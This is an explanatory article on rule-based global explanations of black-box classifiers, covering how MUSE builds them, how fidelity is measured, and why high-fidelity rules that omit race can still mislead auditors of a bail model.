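# Disagreement between faithful rule-based explanations of one model, and its effect on trust

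## Rule-based explanations of a black-box model and how their fidelity is measured

A rule-based explanation of a machine-learning model is a short set of if-then statements that reproduces most of the model's decisions. People want such a summary when they have to decide whether to use a model that is too complicated to read or that its owner keeps secret. One model can have several different summaries of this kind. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) worked with a model that sorts US defendants into "risky" and "not risky" to help judges decide on bail. One set of rules they produced matches the model on 98.9% of the defendants in a test sample and includes race and gender among its conditions. Another set matches on 98.2% and includes neither, although the model uses both. A reader who sees only the second set would not learn from it that the model uses race and gender,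 and most of the law students who saw that set said they would trust the model.

### Black boxes, global explanations and rules

A black box is a model whose outputs a user can observe but whose inner workings the user cannot see or follow. A five-layer neural network is a black box to nearly everyone, and even a simple formula is one if a company refuses to publish it.

A *local* explanation accounts for a single decision, such as why the model rated a particular defendant as risky. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani base the choice on how people will use the model, since a local explanation helps a judge who will review every decision, while a global one helps whoever must vet the model before it makes decisions without a human. The usual way to get a global explanation is to train a second, readable model, called a surrogate, on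 the outputs of the first.

Rules are a popular form for it. A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that the user reads in order, and the first rule that applies gives the answer. Here is an invented one for bail:

1. If the defendant has missed a court date and has three or more prior arrests, then risky.
2. If the defendant is 50 or older, then not risky.
3. If the charge is a felony and the defendant has no job, then risky.
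4. If the defendant has five or more prior arrests, then risky.

Otherwise: not risky.

Suppose a defendant named Dana is 54, unemployed and facing a felony charge, with one prior arrest and no missed court dates. Dana meets neither condition of Rule 1. Rule 2 applies, so the answer is "not risky". Rule 3 also fits Dana, but it isn't used because reading stops at the first rule that applies.

A *decision set* consists of the same kind of rules without the order. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, prefer sets because to understand the tenth rule in a list, a reader has to remember that the first nine failed. But rules in a set can conflict. If the four rules above form a set, Dana fits rules 2 and 3, which give opposite answers, so the set needs a tie-break. A common one is to follow the rule that agrees more often with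 the black box. If rule 2 agrees with it for 80% of the people the rule covers, and rule 3 for 90%, the set labels Dana risky, although the same rules read as a list did not. A set also needs a default for people whom no rule covers, such as a 30-year-old with a job, a misdemeanor charge and no record.

A *two-level decision set* nests such rules inside outer conditions. Each rule is a triple $(q, s, c)$, where $q$ is the outer condition, $s$ the inner condition and $c$ the label, and it applies to a case that satisfies both $q$ and $s$. Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example for a network that diagnoses depression. One outer condition is "under 50 and male", and a rule inside it labels a patient healthy if he has past depression but no insomnia and no melancholy. The outer condition defines a group of people, and the inner rules describe how the model classifies them. The tie-break and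 the default work as before.

### Fidelity

To measure how far an explanation $E$ departs from a black box $B$, Lakkaraju and Bastani define the relative error. In its simplest version it is

$$L(E,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{E(x) \neq B(x)\}\big]$$

Here $x$ is a case drawn from the data distribution $p$, and the term in brackets is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match. $L(E,B)$ is the expected share of cases on which the explanation and the model disagree. *Fidelity* is $1 - L(E,B)$, and a *faithful* explanation has high fidelity. In practice, a researcher runs the explanation and the model on a sample not used to build the explanation and counts the matches. The bail test sample held about 8,000 defendants, so a fidelity of 98.9% means roughly 90 mismatches, and 98.2% means roughly 145.

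Fidelity is always measured over some distribution $p$ of inputs, which need not be the original training data. *NeuroRule* (2026), a method that evolves rule sets to imitate neural networks, can work without that data by sampling the network instead. Fidelity on the sampled inputs may not carry over to the people the model is later used on.

The formula also includes only outputs, not the features that $E$ and $B$ use, so "faithful" has a much narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods for building readable versions of random forests, models that pool the output of hundreds of decision trees. On one simulated task, the method whose predictions came closest to the forest's did poorly at matching the variables the forest used. They warn against treating such a surrogate's decisions as the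 forest's own.

Fidelity is also different from accuracy. Suppose a model predicts the conduct of 100 defendants, and later events show that 80 of its predictions were right. An explanation that matches the model on 95 of the 100 has a fidelity of 95%. If there are only two possible labels, the explanation is right wherever it departs from a wrong prediction and wrong wherever it departs from a right one. It is therefore right about 85 people if all five mismatches fall on the model's mistakes, and about 75 if they all fall on its correct predictions. A rule set that predicted every defendant's conduct correctly would have an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 80%, because it would differ from the model on each of the model's 20 mistakes. It would predict the defendants' conduct better than the model does, but it would be a worse guide to the model than the first explanation because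 it would leave out the errors an auditor would want to find.

Rules can have high average fidelity to a model but much lower fidelity on the inputs it gets wrong. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted compact rules to language models that classify text, for instance as spam or not spam. (Their method reads the classifier's internal activations, so it is not strictly a black-box method.) Over six yes-or-no tasks, rules with 16 variables reached an average fidelity of 88.8%. On the 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong, the rules matched the classifier's output only 66.2% of the time.

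### How MUSE builds an explanation

An extended version of MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) produced the two bail rule sets. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original MUSE, which returns a two-level decision set for any classifier.

MUSE starts from a dataset and the black box's output for each case. It uses those outputs as labels and does not use the true outcomes.

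Next, the apriori algorithm finds combinations of conditions, such as "50 or older and female", that are true of enough cases. In the published experiments, the minimum was 1% of cases. The combinations go into two pools, $\mathcal{ND}$ for outer conditions and $\mathcal{DL}$ for inner ones, which have the same contents unless the user specifies otherwise. Each candidate rule combines an outer condition, an inner condition and a label, so 100 conditions in each pool and two labels give 20,000 candidates.

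MUSE then looks for the subset $R$ of candidates that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \lambda_i f_i(R)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ set the balance between five quantities:

- the number of conditions in the whole set, which should be low;
- the number of features that occur both in an outer condition and in an inner rule, also low;
- the overlap, meaning how many cases fall under two rules at once, summed over all pairs of rules, again low;
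- the cover, meaning how many cases fall under at least one rule, which should be high;
- the disagreement, meaning how many cases each rule labels differently from the black box, summed over the rules, which should be low.

In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues also capped explanations at 20 rules, seven conditions in any one outer or inner part, and five different outer conditions. They started each weight at 100 and lowered the weights one at a time for as long as the rules still covered at least 95% of a validation sample, put no more than 5% of it under multiple rules, and agreed with the black box on at least 85% of it.

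The disagreement score is close to fidelity but not identical. It counts a case twice if two wrong rules cover it, and not at all if no rule covers it, even if the default then gets the case wrong. The overlap and cover terms keep both effects small. More importantly for the bail example, none of the five terms depends on which features the black box uses. Two rules of equal length that cover the same people and give the same label have the same disagreement score, even if one is about race and the other is about owning a house.

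Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method always finds it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. MUSE uses local search instead. It starts with the highest-scoring candidate rule, then deletes a rule, or adds one while removing up to three others, whenever the change raises the total by more than a small fixed factor. When no such change is left, it sets the result aside and repeats the search on the remaining candidates. After four rounds, it returns the best of the four sets.

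This procedure is proven to reach a total score of at least about one fifth of the best possible. The guarantee is weak because the objective keeps every term positive by subtracting each penalty from a very large ceiling. For disagreement the ceiling is $N \times |\mathcal{ND}| \times |\mathcal{DL}|$, where $N$ is the number of cases. With 100 conditions in each pool, the ceiling is $10{,}000N$, while twenty rules can lose at most $20N$, even if every rule is wrong on every case. Unless the weight on cover is enormous, a set with no rules at all would meet the guarantee, so any confidence in a MUSE explanation has to come from its measured fidelity.

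MUSE outputs one good rule set, but nothing in the search shows that it is the only one. The method also lets users get others. For example, a doctor who wants to know how a model treats smokers can restrict the outer pool to conditions about smoking, and MUSE will return a different explanation of the same model. Lakkaraju and Bastani similarly restricted the candidate pools by removing race and gender.

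### The original results

Lakkaraju and colleagues report results for a five-layer neural network trained on the medical records of about 33,000 people, some with a diagnosis of depression. MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the rival rule methods needed at least twenty to match it. The figure for the 2017 version of the method is about 85%, in what looks like the same comparison. At these levels of fidelity, the explanation is wrong about the network's output for between one patient in seven and one in five. The bail explanations have much higher fidelity, probably because the "black box" in that study was itself a two-level decision set, whose structure the rules could copy.

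In the user study, 33 people each saw rules from one of three methods and answered five questions about what the network would predict for a given patient. Another 11 people answered the same questions with MUSE explanations tailored to each question, so a question about smoking and exercise came with rules grouped by those two features.

| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Average time per question |
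|---|---|---|
| MUSE, tailored to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| One-level decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

The large speed differences fit the argument that lists are hard to read. But the groups were small, and an answer counted as correct if it followed from the displayed rules. The study therefore measured how well people read an explanation. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the rules were wrong about it.

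MUSE no longer leads on fidelity. In *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared it with their own method, MAGIX, on ten datasets. With 20 rules each, MUSE scored lower on all ten. For a model that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms, MUSE scored 76.5% and MAGIX 98.0%. On a forest dataset, MUSE scored 19.8% and MAGIX 71.8%. Part of the gap arises because they counted every case that no rule covered as a failure, whereas MUSE as published would have given such cases its default label.

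### Current uses

*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends extracting new if-then rules from ordinary prediction models every week for compliance audits and regulatory reports. A newer use of rule extraction is to explain language models that screen other text for harmful content. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extracted global rules from two such models, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. Across seven test collections, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% for Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for LlamaGuard. They also gave rules to 18 colleagues and asked them to predict whether the screening model would call each of ten prompts harmful or harmless. Those given the new rules were right 60% of the time, and those given rules from an older method were right 58% of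 the time.

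## What it means for two faithful explanations to disagree

Two rule sets for the same model can differ in four ways. They can be different wordings of the same function. They can give different outputs for some cases. They can use different features but give the same output for every case in the data. Finally, they can imply different things about what would happen if one feature of a case changed and everything else stayed the same. This last difference matters most to someone who wants to know whether a bail model uses race, and it need not affect the fidelity score.

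### Four kinds of difference

A rule-based explanation can mention a feature it does not depend on. A model *depends* on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output for some input. Suppose a rule set labels defendants risky if they have more than three prior arrests, and otherwise not risky. An equivalent set splits the first rule in two, with one rule for Black defendants with more than three arrests and another for all other defendants with more than three arrests, and both rules give the label "risky". The second set mentions race, but changing a defendant's race never changes the label, so neither set depends on race. Unneeded conditions like this are common. Huang and Marques-Silva, who turn decision trees into decision sets, note that most paths through a tree contain conditions that are redundant for explaining the prediction.

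If another rule set puts the threshold at more than four arrests, it gives a different label to everyone with exactly four. This is a factual disagreement about the model's outputs, easily settled by running the model on a person with four arrests.

Suppose that every defendant in a court's records either owns a house or pays rent, but not both. The rules "if the defendant pays rent, then risky" and "if the defendant does not own a house, then risky" give every defendant the same label. Both correctly summarize the model's past outputs, and measuring their fidelity on those records can't distinguish them.

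The two rules disagree about some people who are not in the records. For example, a tenant who moves in with her parents no longer pays rent but still owns no house. The rent rule now labels her "not risky", while the house rule still labels her "risky". The model gives her only one label, so at most one of the rules matches it.

Rule sets can differ in this way even when they use the same features. If all the young defendants in a sample have been arrested before and none of the older ones have, then "young and previously arrested" picks out the same people as "young or previously arrested". But removing a young defendant's arrests would change only the "and" rule's label.

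The what-if difference is the real conflict because it remains even when the outputs match, and because the two answers can't both be true of one model. It is also closest to what a defendant would want to know: would I have got a different label if I were white? A court administrator who only wants to forecast how many people a model will label risky next month doesn't need that answer and can use either rule, as long as next month's defendants resemble last month's. Dependence on race is also not the only possible fault in a bail model, since a model that ignores race can still treat Black defendants worse through a *proxy*, a feature that correlates with race well enough to stand in for it.

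### How often the outputs can differ

Faithful explanations can't differ much in their outputs. Let $E$ and $E'$ be two explanations of a model $B$, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. If they give a defendant different labels, the model can't match both, so at least one of them departs from the model on that defendant. Every case on which the explanations differ from each other is therefore a case that counts toward $e_1$ or $e_2$:

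$$L(E,E') \le L(E,B) + L(B,E') = e_1 + e_2$$

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this inequality as a step toward a theorem about misleading explanations. A third bail rule set in their study matches the model on 97.3% of the test sample. Its error is 2.7% and the 98.2% set's is 1.8%, so the two can give different labels to at most 4.5% of defendants, or about 360 of the 8,000. For the 98.9% set, which includes race, and the 98.2% set, which doesn't, the limit is 2.9%, or about 230 defendants.

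With only two possible labels, two explanations that both depart from the model on the same person must agree with each other about that person. The share of cases on which they differ is therefore $e_1 + e_2 - 2m$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares on which each departs from the model and $m$ is the share on which both do. The 97.3% and 98.2% sets differ on the full 4.5% of cases only if they have no mismatches in common. If every mismatch of the better set is also a mismatch of the worse one, they differ on 0.9%.

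The bound applies to the sample as a whole, but the differences may be concentrated in one group. Two explanations that differ on 4.5% of the sample could differ on 45% of a group that makes up a tenth of it. The bound also rises as fidelity falls. Two explanations with a fidelity of 80%, roughly what MUSE reached on the depression network, could give different outputs for up to 40% of patients, which would be a serious disagreement even judged by outputs alone.

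### The two bail rule sets side by side

Lakkaraju and Bastani print both the bail model and the 98.2% explanation of it. In plain words, the model's rules are:

- **Defendants who are not Black:** risky with a prior felony and an "active" crime status; not risky with no prior convictions.
- **Black defendants:** risky if male and not paying rent; risky if living without a partner and without a college education; not risky if 35 or older with children; not risky with wages of at least $70,000.
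- **Anyone no rule covers:** not risky.

The explanation's rules are:

- **Felony charge:** risky with a missed court date and at least one prior arrest; risky with an "active" crime status, no house and no children; not risky with no prior convictions, a college education and a house.
- **Misdemeanor charge, more than one prior arrest:** risky after an earlier stay in jail; not risky if married with children and a house; not risky if living with a partner, college-educated and paying rent.
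- **Misdemeanor charge, at most one prior arrest:** risky with no children, no house and an earlier stay in jail; not risky if 50 or older with children and no missed court date.
- **Anyone no rule covers:** not risky.

The model uses eleven features and the explanation uses thirteen, and they share seven. Race, gender, wages and prior felonies appear only in the model. The larger difference is that the model's rules for Black defendants don't use criminal record, while the explanation relies mostly on arrests, jail and missed court dates. Relying on these features makes the explanation look like an ordinary and fairly sensible bail policy.

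For example, James is a 25-year-old Black man with no children who doesn't pay rent, earns less than $70,000 and faces a first misdemeanor charge with no record. The model labels him risky because he is a Black man who doesn't pay rent, and he is too young and earns too little for either of the "not risky" rules. The explanation groups him with misdemeanor defendants who have at most one prior arrest. No rule covers him, because he has never been in jail and is under 50, so he gets the default label, "not risky".

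If James were white and nothing else about him changed, the model's label would become "not risky", because he has no prior convictions. The explanation's label would stay "not risky".

The explanation's label for James doesn't match the model's, which lowers its fidelity. But the explanation can also be wrong about race when the labels match. Robert is a Black man of 30 with no children and no college education. He doesn't pay rent, earns less than $70,000 and faces a felony charge, with one prior arrest and a missed court date but no convictions. The model labels him risky because he is a Black man who doesn't pay rent. The explanation labels him risky because of the arrest and the missed court date. This match raises the explanation's fidelity, but if Robert were white, the model would label him not risky and the explanation would still label him risky.

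A white defendant with Robert's history would also be a mismatch, so at a fidelity of 98.2% the test sample can't contain many such defendants. In general, an error about a what-if case lowers the score only in proportion to the number of real people who resemble that case. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't break the mismatches down by race or charge, so readers can't tell how they are distributed.

### From "the rules omit race" to "the model ignores race"

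A reader of the 98.2% rule set might reason like this:

1. The rules match the model on 98.2% of defendants.
2. The rules don't mention race.
3. So changing a defendant's race never changes the label the rules give.
4. If rules match a model on nearly all defendants, then a change that never affects the rules' label never affects the model's label either.
5. So changing a defendant's race never changes the model's label.

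Steps 1 and 2 are true, and step 3 follows from step 2. Step 5 would follow if step 4 were true, but James and Robert are counterexamples to step 4. The inference probably feels natural because few people would write step 4 down.

A valid replacement for step 4 would bound how often race changes the model's label. Let $x$ be a defendant and $x'$ the same defendant with only the race changed. Let $e$ be the share of real defendants on whom the rules and the model differ, and $e'$ the share of altered defendants on whom they differ. The rules give $x$ and $x'$ the same label, so if the model gives them different labels, the rules must differ from the model on one of them. Race therefore changes the model's label for at most $e + e'$ of defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that $e$ is 1.8% but give no figure for $e'$, and without one the fidelity score puts no limit on how often race matters.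 Even a fidelity of 100% would not be enough, as they prove for a case with two perfectly correlated features.

It is also wrong to infer that a model uses race because the rules explaining it mention race. Rudin (2018) makes this point about COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation with the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are Black" could match such a score well and still be false.

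The bail study has another example of this. The rule set with the highest fidelity of the three, at 98.9%, correctly includes race and gender, but it also includes prior jail time and missed court dates, which the model does not use.

### Explanations organized around different questions

Sometimes two explanations contain different features because their users asked about different things. Lakkaraju and colleagues show two MUSE explanations of one neural network that diagnoses depression. In the default version, MUSE chooses the outer conditions, while in the customized version they are limited to exercise and smoking.

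These explanations can both be right. Imagine a simple model that diagnoses depression in patients who have insomnia and who also either smoke or are at least 50. Organized by age, its rules are:

- **50 or older:** depression if the patient has insomnia.
- **Under 50:** depression if the patient has insomnia and smokes.

Organized by smoking, they are:

- **Smokers:** depression if the patient has insomnia.
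- **Non-smokers:** depression if the patient has insomnia and is 50 or older.

With "healthy" as the default, the two versions give the same diagnosis for every possible patient and the same answer to every what-if question, so a doctor could switch between them without learning anything false.

Whether a feature appears in such an explanation is weak evidence of whether the model uses it. In their 2017 paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues print a default explanation of a depression network. The explanation has seven inner rules. Its outer conditions are about age and sex, and most of the inner rules combine symptoms with past or family depression. Exercise appears in one rule and smoking in none. A reader who concluded that the network ignores smoking would make the same mistake as the reader of the bail rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that a generic explanation may leave out the features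 a user cares about, so they let users customize it. The prominence of smoking in a customized version doesn't show that the network depends on it either, because smoking is there at the user's request.

The real default and customized explanations are only approximations, so they may conflict too. To find out, someone would have to run both on the same patients and compare what each implies when a single feature changes.

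Customization lets the inner rules contain any other feature, but Lakkaraju and Bastani kept race and gender out of both levels of the bail rules. As a result, no rule could show that the model relied on race, even if it relied on it heavily.

### Two senses of "faithful"

Rudin objects more generally that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation is therefore inaccurate somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that a user can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. On this view, two explanations disagree because both are wrong, but in different places.

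How much of this is right depends on what "faithful" means, and the literature uses the word in two ways. In the MUSE papers, a faithful explanation gives the same labels as the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the word for an explanation that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Rudin uses it in much the same way, and points out that an explanation can perform almost identically to a black box but use completely different features, which makes it unfaithful to what the black box computes. The 98.2% rule set is faithful in the MUSE sense but unfaithful in Rudin's.

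The output errors are the smaller problem with the bail rules, though Rudin is right that an approximation has errors. Whether 1.8% is too many depends on the use. The rules are wrong about race even for Robert, whose label they get right, so higher fidelity wouldn't necessarily fix that. A less faithful rule can also be less misleading. Suppose a model's threshold is three arrests for defendants under 21 and four for everyone else. The single rule "four or more arrests, then risky" leaves out age and mislabels some young defendants, so it would match its model less closely than the 98.2% set does if enough of the defendants were young. But it would be less misleading, because it contains only a feature that the model depends on.

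Jacovi and Goldberg connect the two senses through the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which they call the Model Assumption. They identify it as an assumption behind other researchers' tests, without judging its merits. One direction is fairly safe. If an explanation and a model give different outputs for the same input, they can't be reasoning in the same way. Fidelity tests rely on this inference, so they can show that an explanation is unfaithful. To trust the bail rules about race, a reader needs the other direction, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, but it fails in that case.

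We can tell whether a model depends on a defendant's race without knowing its whole reasoning process. Two programs that compute the same function by different steps respond identically to every change in race. A rule set that matched the model on every possible input, including combinations of features that no real person has, would therefore be right about what the model depends on, even if its internal steps were different. The fidelity score falls short because it covers too narrow a range of inputs.

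Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation, as an approximation, loses information and will fail somewhere, but they draw a milder conclusion than Rudin does. Since practically every explanation would fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of the inputs. A bail explanation might be reliable for defendants with long records and unreliable for first offenders like James. Grading faithfulness this way seems more useful than Rudin's verdict, provided that someone does it by region instead of reporting only a single average of 98.2%.

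Rudin would rather call these rule sets "summaries of predictions" or "trends". These terms help because, as summaries of predictions, the bail rules with race and the bail rules without it are both accurate to within two percentage points and don't contradict each other. They conflict when a reader takes them as accounts of what the model uses.

Rudin mainly recommends using a readable model in the first place, so that no separate explanation is necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs checking. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that assigns weights to words. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. This caution applies less to a short rule list that makes the decisions itself, because the rules are the computation. A reader could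 still mistake a redundant condition in the list for a feature that matters.

Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes it as the model's actual reasoning about whether someone will reoffend. The 98.2% bail rules are close to that case because they look like reasons a judge might give.

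### Similar effects with different causes

In work on prediction, the best-known form of disagreement is between models, not between explanations of one model. Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. Given 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and many of the resulting equations can have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each equation gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

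In Breiman's case, each equation depends on its own five variables. The uncertainty is about the world that produced the data, and Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that people who model data can't determine which model generated it. A black box is easier to investigate, since anyone with access can at least run it on an altered case.

The case of COMPAS shows the difference between a rival model and an explanation. Rudin's 2018 paper describes a three-rule list, based on age and past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 inputs. The list is a rival to COMPAS and not an explanation of it, because its purpose is to predict arrests, not COMPAS scores. ProPublica's linear model was an attempt to approximate COMPAS, so unlike the list, it can be right or wrong about COMPAS.

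The two problems share their mathematics. A surrogate is itself fitted to labeled data, so many surrogates can fit about equally well, for the same reason that many regressions can. But evidence about one problem doesn't necessarily apply to the other. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 tree-based models to relate a car's actions to the objects around it, and the models' performance varied by no more than 2%. They then ranked the features behind each model's predictions using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The rankings disagreed significantly, but each described a different model, so all of them could be correct.

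Different explanation methods can also disagree about a single decision by one model. Suppose James lives alone and never went to college. Two of the bail model's "risky" rules now apply to him, one because he is male and pays no rent, the other because he has no partner and no college education. A method that changes one feature at a time and checks whether the label changes will pick out race but not rent, gender, partner or college, because changing any one of those four leaves one of the rules still applying. A method that looks for a rule that produces the label might return "Black, male, pays no rent". Both results are accurate, and they differ because the methods measure different things. By contrast, the bail rule sets differ even though Lakkaraju and Bastani built and scored them in the same way.

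Finally, one method can give different results on slightly different data. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, the resulting decision tree could be quite different from the original but have almost the same test error. Breiman called this *instability* and linked it to the Rashomon effect, in which many models have nearly the same error, so a small change in the data is enough to move the result from one to another. Instability is therefore a sign that alternatives exist, but a stable result may have alternatives too. If a method with no access to race returned the same bail rules from every resample, those rules would still be wrong about James and Robert.

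## Why correlated features let different rules fit the same model

Two features are correlated if knowing one helps to predict the other. When a model tests one and an explanation tests the other, their outputs will often match, and every match raises the explanation's fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani give this as the reason misleading explanations exist, since rules that aren't allowed to mention race can reconstruct it from correlated features such as zip code. They prove one theorem for perfect correlation and another for the general case. Even without correlation, rules can leave out a feature with little loss of fidelity if it seldom changes the model's output.

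### Two features that are always equal

The theorems rely on a prediction of when a user will trust the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation *acceptable* if it includes the features users expect (desired features) and omits the features users think a model must not use (prohibited features). They predict that a user will trust the model if the explanation is acceptable and its error is below some tolerance. They also predict that a user who saw the model itself would trust it only if it was acceptable in the same sense. An explanation is *potentially misleading* if these two predictions differ.

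Theorem 3.1 in their paper states that an explanation with perfect fidelity can be potentially misleading. The proof is an example:

1. Each case consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first is a desired feature and the second a prohibited one.
2. The value of $x_1$ comes from a bell curve centered on zero, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$.
3. The model outputs 1 if $x_2 \ge 0$, and otherwise 0.
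4. The explanation outputs 1 if $x_1 \ge 0$, and otherwise 0.
5. In every case the two numbers have the same sign, so the two outputs match. The error $L(E,B)$ is 0 and the fidelity is 100%.
6. The explanation is acceptable and the model is not, so the explanation is potentially misleading.

No data from this distribution can separate the two rules, because every case, including any in a held-out test sample, has $x_1 = x_2$. The rules differ on a case such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, where the model outputs 0 and the explanation outputs 1, but such a case never occurs. To tell the rules apart, someone would have to construct such an input and run the model on it.

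We also can't tell from the data why the model tests $x_2$ rather than $x_1$. In the example, the true outcome is 1 exactly when $x_2 \ge 0$, but a model that tested $x_1$ would also have predicted it perfectly. Similarly, because each defendant either owns a house or pays rent, but never both, a model could test either feature and make the same predictions.

### Proxies that are sometimes wrong

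Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. Imagine a bail model that labels every man risky and every woman not risky, and an explanation that can use the height, first name and occupation in the court's records but not gender. Suppose that being tall, having a name more common among men and working in a mostly male trade are each true of 90% of the men and 10% of the women. The rule "if the defendant is tall, then risky" has a fidelity of 90%.

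Three such proxies do better than one if their errors are independent, meaning that being misled by a defendant's height makes it no more likely that the name or the job will mislead too. The explanation can take a majority vote, and as a rule list the vote is short:

1. If the defendant is tall and has a male name, then risky.
2. If the defendant is not tall and does not have a male name, then not risky.
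3. If the defendant works in a mostly male trade, then risky.
4. If the defendant does not work in a mostly male trade, then not risky.

Height and name are both right for 81% of defendants and both wrong for 1%, and the first two rules label all of these people. Rules 3 and 4 label the other 18% by occupation, which is right for 90% of them and adds 16.2 percentage points. The list therefore matches the model on 97.2% of defendants without using gender.

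For any odd number $n$ of proxies like these, the fidelity of a majority vote is

$$F_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{\,n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ of the proxies are right. The last column below gives the number of "risky" rules in a set that has one such rule for each smallest possible majority of the proxies and predicts "not risky" otherwise.

| Proxies | Fidelity | "Risky" rules |
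|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 3 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 10 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 35 |

The original MUSE experiments capped explanations at 20 rules, so the five-proxy set would fit under the cap and the seven-proxy set would not. Weaker proxies make the cap harder to meet, because an accurate vote needs many more of them. If each proxy is right only 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78.4% of the time, and it takes about 21 proxies to reach 97%. A set with one rule for each possible majority of 11 would then have more than 350,000 rules.

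The assumption that errors are independent may be roughly true for height and first name, but proxies for race such as income, housing and neighborhood are probably wrong about the same people. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports errors of this kind in linked voter and insurance records from North Carolina. A method that guesses a person's race from name and address made errors that varied systematically with the racial makeup and economic conditions of the zip code.

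Shared errors limit the fidelity a vote can reach. Suppose each proxy is still wrong about 10% of defendants, but all the proxies are wrong about half of these people. The rules' fidelity then can't exceed 95%, however many proxies they use, and with three it is about 94%. If instead no two of the three proxies are ever wrong about the same person, the vote is always right.

Some real datasets contain very good proxies for gender. In Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) identifies the values "husband" and "wife" as proxies for being male and female. These values don't indicate the gender of unmarried people, but a rule list can use them first and then use other proxies for everyone else. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that names on resumes can reveal gender, and so can combinations of features, such as the pages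 in a person's browsing history. Fairness researchers call this *redundant encoding*, and it is why deleting gender from a model's inputs doesn't stop the model from treating men and women differently. Deleting race and gender from an explanation's candidate conditions, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did, also leaves the proxies available.

Auditors often rank features by mutual information to find proxies. This measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another, on average over the whole dataset, so it can miss proxies that apply to few people. In the census data, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* found that having the United States as a native country scored higher as an indicator of being Asian or Pacific Islander than having China, India or Vietnam, even though coming from Vietnam is a much stronger sign for the people it applies to.

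### Features that seldom matter

Because fidelity is an average, an explanation can also omit a feature that has no proxies and still have high fidelity, as long as the feature rarely changes the model's output. Let $q$ be the share of defendants whose label would change if only their race changed. If rules can be as long as necessary, some set of rules omits race and has a fidelity of at least $1 - q/2$.

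To see why, we can sort the defendants into groups whose members are identical in everything except race. In some groups the model gives everyone the same label, and the rules can assign that label too. In the others the model's label depends on race, and the rules give everyone the group's more common label, so they differ from the model on at most half of the group. These groups contain a share $q$ of all defendants, so the rules differ from the model on at most $q/2$ of all defendants.

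Biswas and Sarkar (2021), in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function*, prove a version of this for functions with yes-or-no inputs, where every combination of inputs is equally likely. They call $q$ the *influence* of a variable, and in their proof they also pick the more common output in each group. In their setting, any function that ignores the variable is wrong on at least a fraction $q/2$ of inputs. Inputs come in pairs that differ only in that variable, and a function that ignores it gives both inputs in a pair the same output, so it gets one wrong whenever the correct outputs differ.

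Suppose a bail model uses race only for the 4% of defendants charged with one particular offense, and labels the Black defendants among them risky and the others not risky. If half of them are Black, rules that call everyone with this charge "not risky" can reach 98% fidelity, which is close to the fidelity of the actual bail rules that omit race. But the mismatches are all Black defendants whom the model labels risky because of their race, and fidelity among people with this charge is only 50%.

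Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that a surrogate could closely match a neural network that predicts numbers and still miss the network's gains in accuracy over simpler models. Some high-fidelity surrogates predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on it.

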